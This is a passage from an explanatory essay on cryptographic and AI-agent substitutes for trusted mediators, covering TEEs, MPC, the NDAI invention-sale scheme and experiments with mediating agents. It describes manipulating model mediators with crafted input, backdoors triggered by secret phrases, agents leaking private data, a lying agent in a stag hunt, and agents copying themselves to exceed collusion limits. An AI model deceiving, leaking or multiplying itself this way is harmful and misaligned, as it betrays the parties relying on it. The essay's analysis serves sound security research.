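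Pass and colleagues also consider hardware that leaks everything except its signing key. If both players have it, they can still use it to make commitments. Tramèr and others had shown in a simpler model that such hardware can produce zero-knowledge proofs. The two drivers could therefore use it to check each other's steps when they draw from an encrypted list, and rely on the encryption for secrecy. This works only while the signing key stays secret, but the TEE.fail attack extracted such a key from an up-to-date machine.

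## Can a confined AI model act as the mediator?

A TEE can run any program, but the players first have to agree on one. This is easy in Chicken, because the mediator only has to pick from a short list of pairs of actions. Many jobs that real mediators do don't reduce to a list or a formula. For example, nobody can write down in advance exactly how to tell whether two research groups are working on the same idea, or how to value an unpublished invention.

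MPC needs the function written out exactly, step by step. This works for negotiation when each party's preferences are already written as a formula. A protocol in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) keeps every agent's formula secret during the negotiation, and its designers ran it with up to 17 agents on a laptop. A language model could instead read documents, compare proposals and bargain in ordinary language, and its operator could then erase everything it had read.

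A model is also a function, so in principle its owner could prove cryptographically that it ran correctly. But *VET Your Agent* (2025) reports that even optimised proof systems can handle only small and medium-sized models, such as those in the class of GPT-2 (2019). Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can run much larger ones.

### A third party that forgets

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose a *Trusted Capable Model Environment* (TCME). They introduce it with Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. The two people agree on a model and on a prompt for identifying the bigger of two numbers. They also agree that the inputs must be 32-bit integers and that the model may answer only "first" or "second".

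A TCME needs three properties:

- The model is stateless. It keeps nothing from one use to the next, so it can't reveal later what it read, or treat people differently because of an earlier session.
- The players fix in advance what information may go in and come out. They can also verify that the system is using the agreed model, prompt and limits.
- The model is trustworthy, and good enough at the task for the players to accept its answers.

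In an idealised version, the model is built into a chip. The players compare an X-ray of the chip with its blueprints, put the chip in a Faraday cage, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory. The nearest thing available today is a trusted execution environment (TEE), but Shumailov and colleagues say that TEEs on graphics processors such as Nvidia's H100 don't protect data in memory the way TEEs on ordinary processors do. The graphics processors' TEEs don't guarantee statelessness either, so operators may have to switch the machine off and on between uses.

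In one example, research groups submit lists of their current projects to a model and learn only whether they are competing. In another, a regulator has a model inspect a company's systems and answer YES or NO to whether it stores customers' data insecurely. A landlord could have a model watch camera recordings of rented business premises and report only severe damage.

Their last example is a model that inspects private code before a TEE runs it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains why this would be useful. Remote attestation identifies a program by its hash, which means little to someone who hasn't seen the program. If a model in a TEE audits the code and attaches its report to the hash, anyone who later sees an attestation with that hash can rely on the report without reading the code.

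For small, well-defined tasks, Shumailov and colleagues expect MPC to remain the better choice. Suppose two companies want to know how many of five age groups they both target. Each encodes its target groups as five bits, and an MPC protocol multiplies the corresponding bits and adds the products. This probably uses fewer computing resources than running a model. As the companies add attributes, MPC needs more resources, while the model needs roughly the same amount.

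The model's guarantees are weaker than MPC's, however, because they depend on how well the model performs and whether its environment is secure. Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove a TCME correct, because a request in ordinary language may not define a precise function.

They also tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could check solutions to a standard puzzle, colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no two linked points match. The model judged colourings of a thousand random graphs and was right only 35% of the time. When it accepted a colouring, it was right in 83% of cases, but it accepted only 14% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so a program that always answered YES would have done much better.

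The prompt may have contributed to the poor result, because it numbered the colours 1 to 3 in the instructions but 0 to 2 in the example. The model also dates from 2024, so the test is weak evidence about current models. Models wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than they checked one correctly themselves. Players can read such code and then run it in a TEE or under MPC, without relying on the model's judgement.

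### Selling an idea without giving it away

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes solving it by having AI agents bargain for both sides inside a TEE.

In their model, an invention is worth $\omega$ if the buyer invests in it. Only the inventor knows $\omega$, and without the buyer, the inventor can earn only a fraction of it, $\alpha_0\omega$. If the buyer can take whatever it sees, the inventor shows nothing, so the inventor gets $\alpha_0\omega$ and the buyer gets nothing.

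With a TEE, the sale goes like this:

1. The inventor gives its agent the invention, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
2. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both agents accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

The whole program does the mediator's job, because it takes in private information and releases only the agreed result. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal equally, as in the standard Nash bargaining solution. The price is therefore

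$$P = \alpha_0\omega + \tfrac{1}{2}(\omega - \alpha_0\omega) = \frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}\,\omega.$$

Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 20 without it. Without the TEE, the inventor would have 20 and the buyer nothing. With it, they split the gain of 80 equally, so the buyer pays 60 and keeps 40. The inventor has no reason to hold anything back, because showing only half the invention would bring in 30 for that half and 10 from developing the rest alone, which is less than 60. If the TEE is secure enough and the agents do what their owners want, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

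The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the invention has certain properties, but the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, a buyer who wants a forklift learns that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and ends up with an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, because knowing that something is possible may help a rival. An agent that sees the whole invention avoids both problems, provided that it forgets what it saw.

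*Conditional Recall* (2025) studies players who can commit to forgetting information, which a human expert can't do, and finds other uses for this ability. For example, a seller could provide information for a single use, and negotiators could reach agreements they would otherwise avoid out of concern for their reputations.

### How secure and how accurate must it be?

To make theft harder, Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that at least $k$ of them would have to collude to recover it. Each colluder would get $\omega/k$ if they escaped detection and pay a penalty $C$ if they didn't. Writing $p_k$ for the probability of detection, collusion doesn't pay if

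$$(1-p_k)\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le p_k\,C.$$

They calculate this for five providers, any three of which could recover the secret. They assume a 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach. Since larger conspiracies are easier to spot, they treat three colluders as nine separate chances of detection, so $p_3 = 1 - 0.995^9$, or about 4.4%. The secret is then safe if it is worth less than $0.138C$. They estimate $C$ at $7.5 billion, a provider's share of the value of all future profits from TEE services, so the limit is about $1 billion.

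This penalty falls on the company, but its employees could also steal the secret. If one employee at each of three providers stood to lose $10 million, the same formula would protect only secrets worth less than about $1.4 million. The agents also have to read the invention while it is split among the providers, which would require running the language models under MPC. This is far slower than running them in a TEE. If a single TEE reassembled the invention instead, an attacker could steal it by breaking into that TEE alone.

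The agents may also make mistakes. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100, the fair price is 60% of the value, and the buyer's agent misses this price by a random amount in either direction. The inventor's agent rejects any underpayment. The buyer gains on average only if the largest possible error is less than 40. If the buyer gives its agent a budget of 60, the fair price of the best possible invention, this limit rises to 60.

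Stephenson and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit remains. But in their model half of all deals fail, however small the errors are, because half of the errors are underpayments. The buyer can avoid this by telling its agent to aim a little high. For example, if the errors never exceed 5 and the agent aims 5 too high, every deal goes through and the buyer is left with about 15 on average, compared with about 9 without the adjustment and 20 if there were no errors.

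### Experiments with models that mediate and negotiate

Few experiments have put a language model in the mediator's place, and each covers only part of the job.

A mediator first has to find out what the players want. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute with imaginary roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to a system built on GPT-4o, and the rest to professional human mediators. The system inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

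The AI mediator was also too agreeable. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. Students who talked to it attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues afterward, while those who talked to a human attached less. In a second study, new instructions reduced the affirmation rate to 17%.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation during the dispute itself. In 164 online disputes, a person played a seller and GPT-4o played an angry buyer who wanted a refund. Some disputes had a mediator who could see both sides' stated preferences and join the conversation. The mediator was either an untrained person or two GPT-5 models, one of which decided when to intervene while the other wrote the messages.

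| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 55 | 47.3% |
| **None** | 59 | 54.2% |
| **Human** | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence was clearer that the sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages. The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, pairs with the AI tended to reach better joint outcomes than pairs with a human, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Hale and Gratch didn't measure whether the mediators revealed either side's preferences.

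A mediator also has to judge the parties' positions. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts and a DeepSeek model rated the same simulated mediations, with 50 cases for each of three questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.67 on the risk of a lawsuit, 0.52 on how close the parties were to consensus, and 0.36 on how satisfied they were. The experts' agreement with one another on satisfaction was also low, at 0.34, so there may be no clear standard for a model to meet.

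### Will the agents trust the hardware?

The NDAI scheme works only if the inventor's agent reveals the invention. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether models would do this, using ten models and ten inventions. Each model answered a buyer's question about each invention five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

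| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It isn't in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passes | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, their responses varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed about 71% less than when it was only told that it was in a TEE. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models recognise signs of danger but can't reliably recognise safety.

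Suppose the score measured the share of the invention's value that the agent revealed. At the average score of 0.47, the inventor in the earlier example would get about 39 instead of 60, and the buyer about 19 instead of 40. The real loss might be smaller, because the experiment scored only one reply and an agent could reveal more as the bargaining went on.

None of the models ran in a TEE, and the attestation was simulated. A realistic test would be hard to score because a working TEE would hide the conversation from the researchers too. Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried the idea in the board game Diplomacy. They expected private negotiation to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

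An inventor could avoid part of the problem by checking the attestation before sending anything to the TEE. The agent would then only have to follow an instruction to show the invention.

Models can also reveal too much. *MAGPIE* (2025) measures how much private information agents reveal while negotiating with each other. GPT-4 had the highest rate, leaking 56.0% of the private items when its instructions identified them and 61.4% when it had to infer which ones were private. The test is demanding because agents can't complete the tasks without sharing some private information, as an earlier paper also called *MAGPIE* (2025) explains. In the NDAI scheme, such leaks do no harm if the program deletes the conversation, but a mediator that writes to the players afterwards lacks this protection.

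### Steering the model

A player's report to a model is text, which can contain instructions or phrases that push the model towards a particular answer. Limiting the input can prevent this when the reports are numbers, but doesn't help much with long documents, which are the main reason for using a model.

Players who want to verify everything the TEE runs need a model whose weights are public. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that public weights help attackers, who can search for misleading inputs on their own machines. A player could try thousands of versions of its report on a private copy and submit the one that works best. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, but then the other players can't check the model they are relying on.

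This also makes it hard to know whether honesty is optimal, which a communication equilibrium requires. When the mediator's function is written out and each player has only a few types, the players can compare the payoff from every possible lie with the payoff from telling the truth, but they can't do this for every document that someone might write.

In the NDAI scheme, the inventor's agent could try to manipulate the buyer's agent. The budget limits the damage, but the calculation about agent errors assumes the errors are random. If the inventor's agent could always persuade the buyer's agent to spend its whole budget of 60, the buyer would pay 60 for inventions worth 50 on average.

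### What the answers give away

An answer of "first" or "second" reveals at most one bit, but a player who can ask repeatedly can learn much more. In the millionaires' problem, a player could enter a different false figure each time and use each answer to halve the range of the other's possible wealth. With 32-bit integers, 32 questions would be enough to find the exact amount. A stateless model makes this easier because it keeps no record of earlier questions, so something outside the model has to count them and refuse any beyond the agreed number.

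Free text is harder to control. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight commercial models to protect a secret number, then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks. Their attacks recovered the number from the models' answers, and a similar method extracted full Social Security numbers from an agent set up like a commercial product.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also notes that TEEs protect the computation but not the output. It proposes training the model not to repeat sensitive inputs word for word, but that wouldn't stop a mediator in Chicken from giving player 1 a hint. If the mediator told player 1 to play C but added that player 2 was feeling cautious, player 1 would dare. Restricting the model to a fixed list of outputs prevents such hints, although its response time might still reveal something.

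### Whose judgement is it?

Attestation can show which weights are running, but not that the model judges fairly. The model may favour one side because of its training data, or because one of the players trained it. That player could also have added a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it reads a certain phrase. Shumailov and colleagues assume somebody has already checked the model for known backdoors, and describe verifying a model's behaviour as an open problem.

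The players can choose a model that neither of them made and test it by running invented cases twice, swapping their roles the second time. If it favours the same player in both roles, it is biased. This test wouldn't reveal a backdoor that a secret phrase triggers, because only the player who planted the backdoor knows the phrase.

The NDAI scheme needs no neutral judge because each side supplies its own agent. Neither agent has to be fair, since either can refuse the deal. But this works only where refusal is acceptable. The regulator and the company can't settle whether the customers' data is safe by each bringing a model, because if the models give different answers, somebody still has to decide.

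## What has been tried with people, institutions and AI agents?

Recommendations from a trusted mediator or a protocol help only players who follow them. Economists have tested whether people follow such recommendations, usually ones that a computer draws at random.

### Do people follow recommendations?

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, used a version of Chicken in which each player gets 39 if both chicken out (C) and 3 if both dare (D). If only one dares, that player gets 48 and the other gets 9. The computer recommended (C, C) a quarter of the time, and (C, D) and (D, C) three-eighths of the time each. If both players follow the recommendations, each can expect about 31.1, compared with 28.5 if a public coin flip chooses between (C, D) and (D, C). Duffy and Feltovich (2010) report in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that Cason and Sharma's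 subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations.

Cason and Sharma found that subjects were reluctant to follow certain recommendations, and the payoffs suggest why. A player told to chicken out knows that the other player was told the same with probability 2/5. If the other is sure to obey, chickening out and daring both have an expected payoff of 21. But if players disobey one recommendation in five, the other will chicken out 44% of the time instead of 40%. Daring then has an expected payoff of 22.8, compared with 22.2 for chickening out, so a player who has any doubt that the other will obey does better by daring.

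The subjects followed the recommendations when they played against robots that always obeyed. They still did so when another person received the robots' earnings, so envy or generosity doesn't explain why they disobeyed when they played against people. Cason and Sharma conclude that players lacked shared knowledge of what each expected the other to do.

A mediator could allow for some disobedience without lowering payoffs much. If it recommended (C, C) a fifth of the time instead of a quarter, following a recommendation to play C would be as good as daring even when players disobeyed one recommendation in five. If everyone obeyed, the payoff would fall only from 31.1 to 30.6.

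Duffy and Feltovich's game has more slack. Each player gets 7 if both chicken out and 0 if both dare, and if only one dares, that player gets 9 and the other 3. They recruited 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Each subject knew the probabilities behind the recommendations, which came from one of four draws:

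| Draw | Payoff if both obey | Recommendations followed | Expected if players ignored them | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), equally often** | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| **(C, D) and (D, C), equally often** | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| **(D, D) 20%, (C, D) and (D, C) 40% each** | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| **(C, C) 80%, (C, D) and (D, C) 10% each** | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

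The fourth column is the share of recommendations that players would match by chance if they played the equilibrium with private randomising.

The last draw isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears C should dare. Subjects behaved much as they did without recommendations, so they weren't simply trying to please the experimenters. The third draw is a correlated equilibrium, but it is worse for both players than private randomising, and subjects mostly ignored its recommendations too. Given how often subjects obeyed, a player who heard D would have done about equally well by disobeying.

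The first draw is the mediator's usual one in Chicken. Subjects followed it more often than any other, but earned only 0.06 more than the average without recommendations. Both members of a pair obeyed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases both dared, which the computer never recommended. Obeying was still the better choice, given how often the others obeyed. A player told to dare could expect 6.6 from daring and 5.9 from chickening out, and a player told to chicken out could expect 5.0 from obeying and 4.5 from daring.

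By the last five rounds, subjects were following 76% of these recommendations, so they may have been learning. The statistical evidence is weak because each draw had only four sessions of twelve people. The differences in average payoffs between the draws could be due to chance.

### Honesty and talk

When players have private information, a mediator also needs them to report it truthfully. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this with a game in which two players divide a resource. Each is strong or weak, and only that player knows which. If they can't agree, they fight, which destroys part of the resource. Players of equal strength then share what is left, but a strong player facing a weak one takes all of it.

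Suppose the resource is worth 100, fighting reduces it to 70, and half of all players are strong. A strong player gets 70 by fighting a weak opponent and 35 by fighting a strong one, or 52.5 on average, so it will refuse an equal split of 50. It would accept if it thought the probability of a strong opponent was at least 4/7. A mediator who hears both players' reports can choose when to recommend an equal split so that this probability is exactly 4/7. The mediator also has to keep weak players from claiming to be strong, so it sometimes refuses to mediate after such a claim.

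In the experiment, a computer carried out the best plan of this kind, and the subjects knew the plan. They were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other. But they didn't reach peace any more often than subjects who talked directly.

One reason is that the plan leaves strong players indifferent between following it and not, as in Cason and Sharma's game. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, the probability that an opponent is strong drops below 4/7, and strong players should reject the equal split. Casella and colleagues found that subjects rejected it less often than this reasoning predicts, but often enough to cancel the mediator's advantage.

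People can also correlate their actions without any mediator. In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games* (Moreno and Wooders, 1998), three players, Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same shape, Blue and Red got $7.50 each. Otherwise, White got $15. Before choosing, the players could exchange typed messages for 15 minutes, with everyone or privately with one other player.

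In the equilibrium where all three players choose independently at random, Blue and Red match each other half the time and win a quarter of the time. In the experiment, they matched in 59 of 69 plays and won 31, so talking brought them close to winning half the time, the best they could hope for.

This was easier than replacing the mediator in Chicken. Blue and Red wanted the same thing, so one could pick a shape and tell the other. Both could know the whole draw, and they only had to hide it from White. The experiment is therefore better evidence about collusion than about replacing a mediator, since two players used a private channel to upset an equilibrium at the third player's expense.

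### Auctions and trades without a broker

In January 2008, Danish farmers traded contracts for growing sugar beet in an auction that used MPC. Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the beets, could have run the auction itself. But a farmer's bids show how profitable the farm is, and Danisco could have used this in later negotiations.

Three computers did the auctioneer's work instead, one belonging to Danisco, one to the growers' association, and one to the research project that developed the system. Bogetoft and colleagues, who worked on it, reported in 2009 that about 1,200 farmers took part and that the computation took about half an hour. Farmers traded rights to grow about 25,000 tons of beet.

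Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of about 4,000 possible prices, and split these numbers among the three computers with Shamir's method. The computers added up the shares at each price, then searched for the price at which demand equals supply. Since demand falls and supply rises as the price goes up, they could repeatedly halve the range of prices, which takes only about twelve secure comparisons. Each comparison reveals whether the final price is higher or lower than the one tested, which anyone can work out once the final price is public.

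The system kept the bids secret from each of the three organisations as long as all of them ran the agreed program, but any two could have pooled their shares and read every bid. Danisco and the growers' organisation had opposing interests, so the farmers had some reason to believe those two wouldn't collude.

J.P. Morgan's Prime Match (2023) matches clients' orders to buy and sell shares. Clients normally tell the bank what they want to trade, and the bank looks for another client who wants the opposite trade. If word of a large order gets out, the price may move before the client has traded. With Prime Match, the bank and its clients use MPC to search for matches. If one client wants to buy 500 shares and another wants to sell 300, they learn that they can trade 300, the smaller of the two numbers. If there is no match, nobody learns anything about the orders.

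Prime Match protects against participants who cheat, while the sugar-beet system assumed that participants would follow instructions. Prime Match also needs no channels between clients, because all messages pass through the bank. J.P. Morgan put Prime Match into regular use and called it the first live use of MPC in traditional finance.

These systems calculate only sums, comparisons and minimums. Khambhati, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Agents* that MPC still requires too much computation for heavier work, such as data analytics and AI. In their system, Flexroom, the companies use MPC only to control a shared "phantom" identity, which has an account with a cloud provider and sends the provider instructions. None of the companies sees the secret parts of these instructions, and the main computation runs at normal speed.

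The "agent" in Flexroom is a protocol and doesn't have to involve a language model. The main computation runs outside MPC, so the companies are protected from one another but still depend on the cloud services that run it.

### Agents that can't read the data

In *AgentCrypt*, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to limit what AI agents can reveal to one another. They assume that a language model will sometimes make mistakes or be tricked, so they don't rely on it to keep secrets. Each item in a database has a policy on who may read it. When an agent fetches an item, a separate program encrypts it so that only people the policy allows can decrypt it.

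In one example, an assistant has to send Alice the salary of Aron, an employee she manages, but it fetches the record for Aaron, who has a different manager. Alice can't decrypt the message she receives, so the mistake leaves her without an answer but reveals nothing.

Agents can also calculate with the data. By default, only someone allowed to read every input can read the result. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. From the answer, she could work out whether Charlie earns more than that. Because the result depends on Charlie's salary, the program encrypts it so that Alice can't read it.

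This default would stop a mediator from working, because a recommendation usually depends on both players' types. Neither player may see the other's type, so neither could read the recommendation. AgentCrypt allows exceptions for approved programs that compute a particular function and have their own rule about who may read the output. The players would therefore have to write the mediator's function as code, as they do for MPC.

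Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system in 914 scenarios, including impersonation and attempts to manipulate the agents with hidden instructions. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of the scenarios, and the system preserved privacy in all of them. The design guarantees privacy because the encryption works the same way whatever the model does, but the guarantee covers only data that somebody has labelled with the right policy.

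### Agents that only talk

Most groups of AI agents have no such protection, so whether private information stays private depends on what the models write. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much such groups leak in *AgentLeak*. In their tests, one agent divided up a task, such as scheduling a medical appointment, and others carried out the parts. Information counted as leaked if an agent shared more than the task required, even if only with another agent in the same system.

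A test of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered 1,000 scenarios and produced 4,979 valid runs. When agents worked in groups, their final answer leaked private information 27.2% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an agent working alone. But the agents' messages to each other leaked it 68.8% of the time. Checking only the final answers would have missed about three-fifths of the runs with a leak. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

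*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested whether agents can coordinate by talking when one of them lies. In each of five rounds, four agents each broadcast one word and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose stag, each got 10. Otherwise, those who chose hare got 3 and those who chose stag got nothing.

With no designated liar, all four agents chose stag in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then made one agent always announce "stag" and choose hare. Success required all four to choose stag, so the group could no longer succeed. The share of the other three agents choosing stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, and averaged 50% over all five rounds.

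A mediator couldn't have prevented this. One player can reduce the others' payoffs from 10 to 0 by choosing hare, so the equilibrium isn't 1-immune even if a mediator recommends it. Replacing a mediator in the way the theorems describe preserves whatever robustness an equilibrium already has, and this equilibrium had none against a malicious player. An honest agent could do best by switching to hare after the first round, which would earn it 12 points in five rounds, or 2.4 per round.

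Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare permanently and earned about 2.4 per round, while Qwen and Llama kept trying to cooperate and earned about 0.45. El Mir and colleagues describe these as two stable types, but GPT-4o doesn't fit this division. It switched permanently in all 27 relevant trials with groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 with groups of five and six.

They also limited which messages the agents could see, this time without a liar. In a ring, each agent saw the messages of its two neighbours. In a star, one agent saw every message, and the others saw only that agent's. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four chose stag.

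| Messages each agent could see | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 70% | 100% |
| **Ring** | 5% | 100% |
| **Star** | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents failed because they worried about messages they couldn't see, and that the missing information itself did little harm. This is plausible, but the agents in the last column also weren't told how many players there were, so they may have believed they had heard from everyone.

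### Testing whether agents can choose a protocol

None of these agents had to decide for itself to use cryptography. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants to test whether agents can make that decision. Its plan for a funding programme, *Scaling Trust*, proposes public contests with prizes worth millions of pounds, and money for open-source tools and basic research.

In one suggested contest, each agent holds a list of private strings. The agents score a point if they find the strings their lists share, but lose if any of them learns more than that. They would lose by reading out their lists, so they would have to set up something like MPC. Another suggested contest would have agents negotiate inside secure hardware, as in the NDAI scheme.

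The plan describes four levels of security skill for agents. According to the plan, current agents are at the lowest level, where they assist a human expert, and current technology is enough to reach the next, where an agent could pick a suitable known protocol and run it. At the highest level, an agent could invent new protocols.

ARIA also paid for some short preliminary projects. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one in which pairs of AI agents negotiated contracts and wrote them as programs that a public ledger enforces. Samuele Marro, who led the project, says the agents could do this from start to finish, but he gives no success rates.

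### Do the theorems apply to AI agents?

Many of the protocols require players to know one another's payoffs, for example to set the size of a deposit. El Mir and colleagues gave every agent the same payoffs in its prompt, yet some models kept choosing an action that earned them nothing, so a stated payoff is a poor guide to what an agent will do. An agent that acts against its payoffs counts as malicious in Abraham and colleagues' terms, and tolerating malicious players takes a larger group. With a punishment strategy and messages in fixed rounds, a group needs five players to tolerate two rational colluders and seven to tolerate two malicious players.

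The theorems also require a limit on how many players deviate together. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents with the same model, prompt or sources may behave in correlated ways. An input that misleads one copy of a model may mislead all of them.

Suppose all agents running on the same model can fail at once. The protocol of Ben-Or and his co-authors works only if fewer than a third of the players deviate. If a group uses three models, at least one runs a third or more of the agents, so the protocol can't tolerate that model's failure, however many agents there are. The group needs at least four models, each running less than a third of the agents.

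Agents can also create more agents. A group of four can tolerate one deviator, but if the deviator starts two copies of itself and the group admits them, it controls three players out of six. Yang and colleagues note that a claim to tolerate some fraction of malicious agents means little without rules about who counts as a member. A PKI helps only if it records who is behind each key, because one owner could register many keys.

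Copies of a model also cause a problem if they produce their own random numbers, because secret sharing is safe only if nobody can predict the dealer's choices. El Mir and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which makes a model give much the same answer each time it reads the same text. If an agent picked its "random" numbers that way, another copy could work them out by reading the same prompt. The numbers need to come from an ordinary random-number generator.

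Encryption makes private channels easy to build, but the agents also have to keep what they receive private. In AgentLeak, agents leaked information through a shared memory in 46.7% of runs, and they also leaked it through their messages. Splitting a secret into shares doesn't protect it if the holders copy their shares into a memory that the others can read. The platform's operator may also be able to read everything the agents write.

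Finally, the theorems assume that honest players follow the protocol exactly. A language model that calculates shares in its own text may make a mistake, and the other players will see a wrong share whether it was a mistake or a lie. Suppose each of four agents makes a mistake in 16% of runs, independently of the others. In about one run in eight, at least two agents will make mistakes, which is more than the four-player protocol can handle.

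A program can do all these calculations and keep the keys and shares hidden from the model, much as AgentCrypt does with its data. The model would then only decide what to report to the program and whether to follow the recommendation. Its owner could also have the program carry out the recommended action, so the model couldn't choose a different one. The other players would still need evidence that the owner was running that program and hadn't replaced it with one that always dares.

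## What must still be trusted once the mediator is gone?

Abraham and colleagues anticipate the objection that their results only move trust from the mediator to something else, and they largely accept it. Their protocols need channels that nobody can intercept, and some groups also need a public-key infrastructure (PKI), which they must trust instead of the mediator. They reply that people who want to collaborate may find channels and a PKI more trustworthy than an intermediary, and easier to work with.

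This reply is fair because a PKI does much less than a mediator. It holds only public keys, and the same PKI can serve many games. But whoever keeps the record of keys could put their own key next to every name, then read every message and pass on altered versions. The players also rely on more than channels and keys.

### Parameters made in advance

Two players who draw from an encrypted list check each other with zero-knowledge proofs. Those that use coin tosses need no outside help. But many ledgers use much shorter proofs, some of which depend on public parameters that someone must first create from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. In Chicken, a player 1 who had them could tamper with the encrypted list and still "prove" that it was correct.

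The usual safeguard is a *setup ceremony*, in which several people create the parameters by MPC. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that they contribute in turn, and that the result is safe if at least one of them is honest and destroys their secret. In a much simplified version, again modulo 23, the first participant picks the secret 3 and publishes $2^3 = 8$. The second picks 5 and publishes $8^5 = 16$. The result is $2^{15}$, and with realistically large numbers, nobody could find the exponent without both secrets. A player who doesn't trust the others can join the ceremony, contribute honestly and destroy their own secret.

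Zcash, a digital currency that can hide who pays whom and how much, started in 2016 with parameters from such a ceremony. In February 2019, its developer, the Electric Coin Company (2019), disclosed that the parameters had been unsafe. The ceremony had been run as instructed, but the instructions came from a paper whose setup algorithm mistakenly produced some extra numbers. Anyone with these numbers could get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another, which in Zcash would have let them create coins from nothing.

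The files that users downloaded left out the extra numbers, but the public transcript of the ceremony contained them. *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (Sophos, 2019) quotes a tweet by Andrew Miller, a board member of the Zcash Foundation, saying that the risk would have been much higher if the transcript had spread more widely. People need the transcript to verify the ceremony, so making it more widely available for checking would also have let more people forge coins.

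Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, found the flaw in March 2018. The company took down the transcript and claimed to have deleted it by accident, and only four people knew the real reason until an upgrade fixed the flaw in October. The paper had no security proof of its own, and the company had earlier tried to write one without noticing the problem.

The Electric Coin Company believes that nobody forged coins. It found no trace of an attack on the ledger, and the total in the affected pool of hidden coins stayed above zero. But forgery would show up in the total only after people had withdrawn more coins than they had put in. zkSecurity says that nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

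The ceremony also has to be completed. Two services, Veil Cash and FoomCash, skipped the last phase of theirs. This left two parameters that should have been independent with the same placeholder value, so anyone could forge a proof. Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026) attributes the error to "one skipped command". In early 2026, an attacker emptied Veil Cash, which held only 2.9 ether. FoomCash had far more at stake, but according to zkSecurity, well-meaning hackers took the money before thieves could.

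### One actor, many names

A protocol tolerates only a limited number of colluding players, but it can count only keys or accounts. One person can exceed the limit by joining under several names, and an AI agent can do so by copying itself. Designing the protocol to tolerate more colluders doesn't help, because the same person can add more names.

Accounts can be very easy to create. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each, Calcalist reports. Gal Nagli, who led the research, said anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. He had registered about 500,000 himself, according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All*. If so, one person held a third of the accounts. Nagli also obtained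 credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site, Fortune (2026) reports, so limiting each person to one account wouldn't have stopped him from acting as many agents.

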